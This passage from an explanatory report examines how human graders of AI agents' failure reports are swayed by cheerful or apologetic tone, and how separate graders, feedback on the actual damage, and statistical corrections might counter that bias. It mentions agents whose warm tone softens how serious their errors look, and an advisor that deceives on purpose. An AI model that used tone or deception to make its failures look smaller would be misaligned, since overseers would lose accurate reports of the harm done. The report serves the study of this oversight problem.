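Adding a second box to the form doesn't guarantee separate judgments. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study had separate boxes for different kinds of error and still marked irrelevant answers as less factual. It would be safer to have one grader use a list of facts and the logs to judge the harm, and another grader judge the message itself. This roughly doubles the number of graders needed.

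Combining the scores can undo the benefit. Keeman and Keeman gave crisis recognition 30% of the total and empathy 15%, so two extra points on empathy make up for one point lost on crisis recognition. A company that doesn't want an apology to offset the loss of 300 records should apply its escalation threshold to the harm score alone.

### Telling graders the right answer

To help graders learn from their mistakes, the company could also mix in failures whose damage engineers have already measured, then tell graders the actual damage after they rate each one.

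This kind of feedback helped in the first experiment by Jones and colleagues. An advisor that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the participants it disagreed with on the first question and 35% on the fourth. Participants later rated how often the advisor had been wrong at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.0 for an equally bad advisor in the experiment without feedback.

Feedback didn't protect participants completely. The advisor still persuaded 61% of them on a fifth question, which they had felt unsure about. They also couldn't tell why the advisor had been wrong, rating honest error (5.7) and deliberate deception (5.9) as about equally likely. Feedback on damage might therefore do little to improve judgments of whether an agent knew what it was doing.

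The experiments did not vary tone, and their questions had definite answers, which severity ratings lack. An engineer can establish that 300 records are missing, but not that their loss deserves a severity rating of 4. A panel could agree on a reference score, but its members should work from the facts alone, because otherwise their own reactions to tone would affect the score.

If most of the cheerful reports in a practice set describe serious errors, graders may learn to distrust cheerfulness and overrate minor errors in cheerful reports. To prevent this, each tone should appear equally often at each level of severity. The company will also need to add new cases periodically, because graders will begin to recognise the old ones.

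### Adjusting the scores afterwards

The easiest remedy is to correct the graders' scores rather than change how they grade. When Li and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model to correct Chatbot Arena scores for length and formatting, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose substantially.

Such an adjustment can also remove credit for real quality. If an agent is warm and also makes less serious mistakes, an analysis of its ordinary scores might attribute the low severity ratings to warmth and wrongly raise them. The matched-pair test avoids this problem because the organiser chooses the tone, so its estimate is a better basis for a correction.

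Even a good estimate can be wrong for an individual case. In the worked example, the correction would add 0.4 to the score of every warm report. That would be right if each grader had taken off 0.4, but not if some graders had missed errors and the rest had scored them normally. If one person grades each report, and a grader misses an error that deserved a 4 and gives it a 0, the corrected score would be 0.4, still far below the threshold of 3. If another grader notices a milder error and correctly gives it 2.7, the corrected score would be 3.1. The company would then escalate the milder case unnecessarily and still overlook the severe one.
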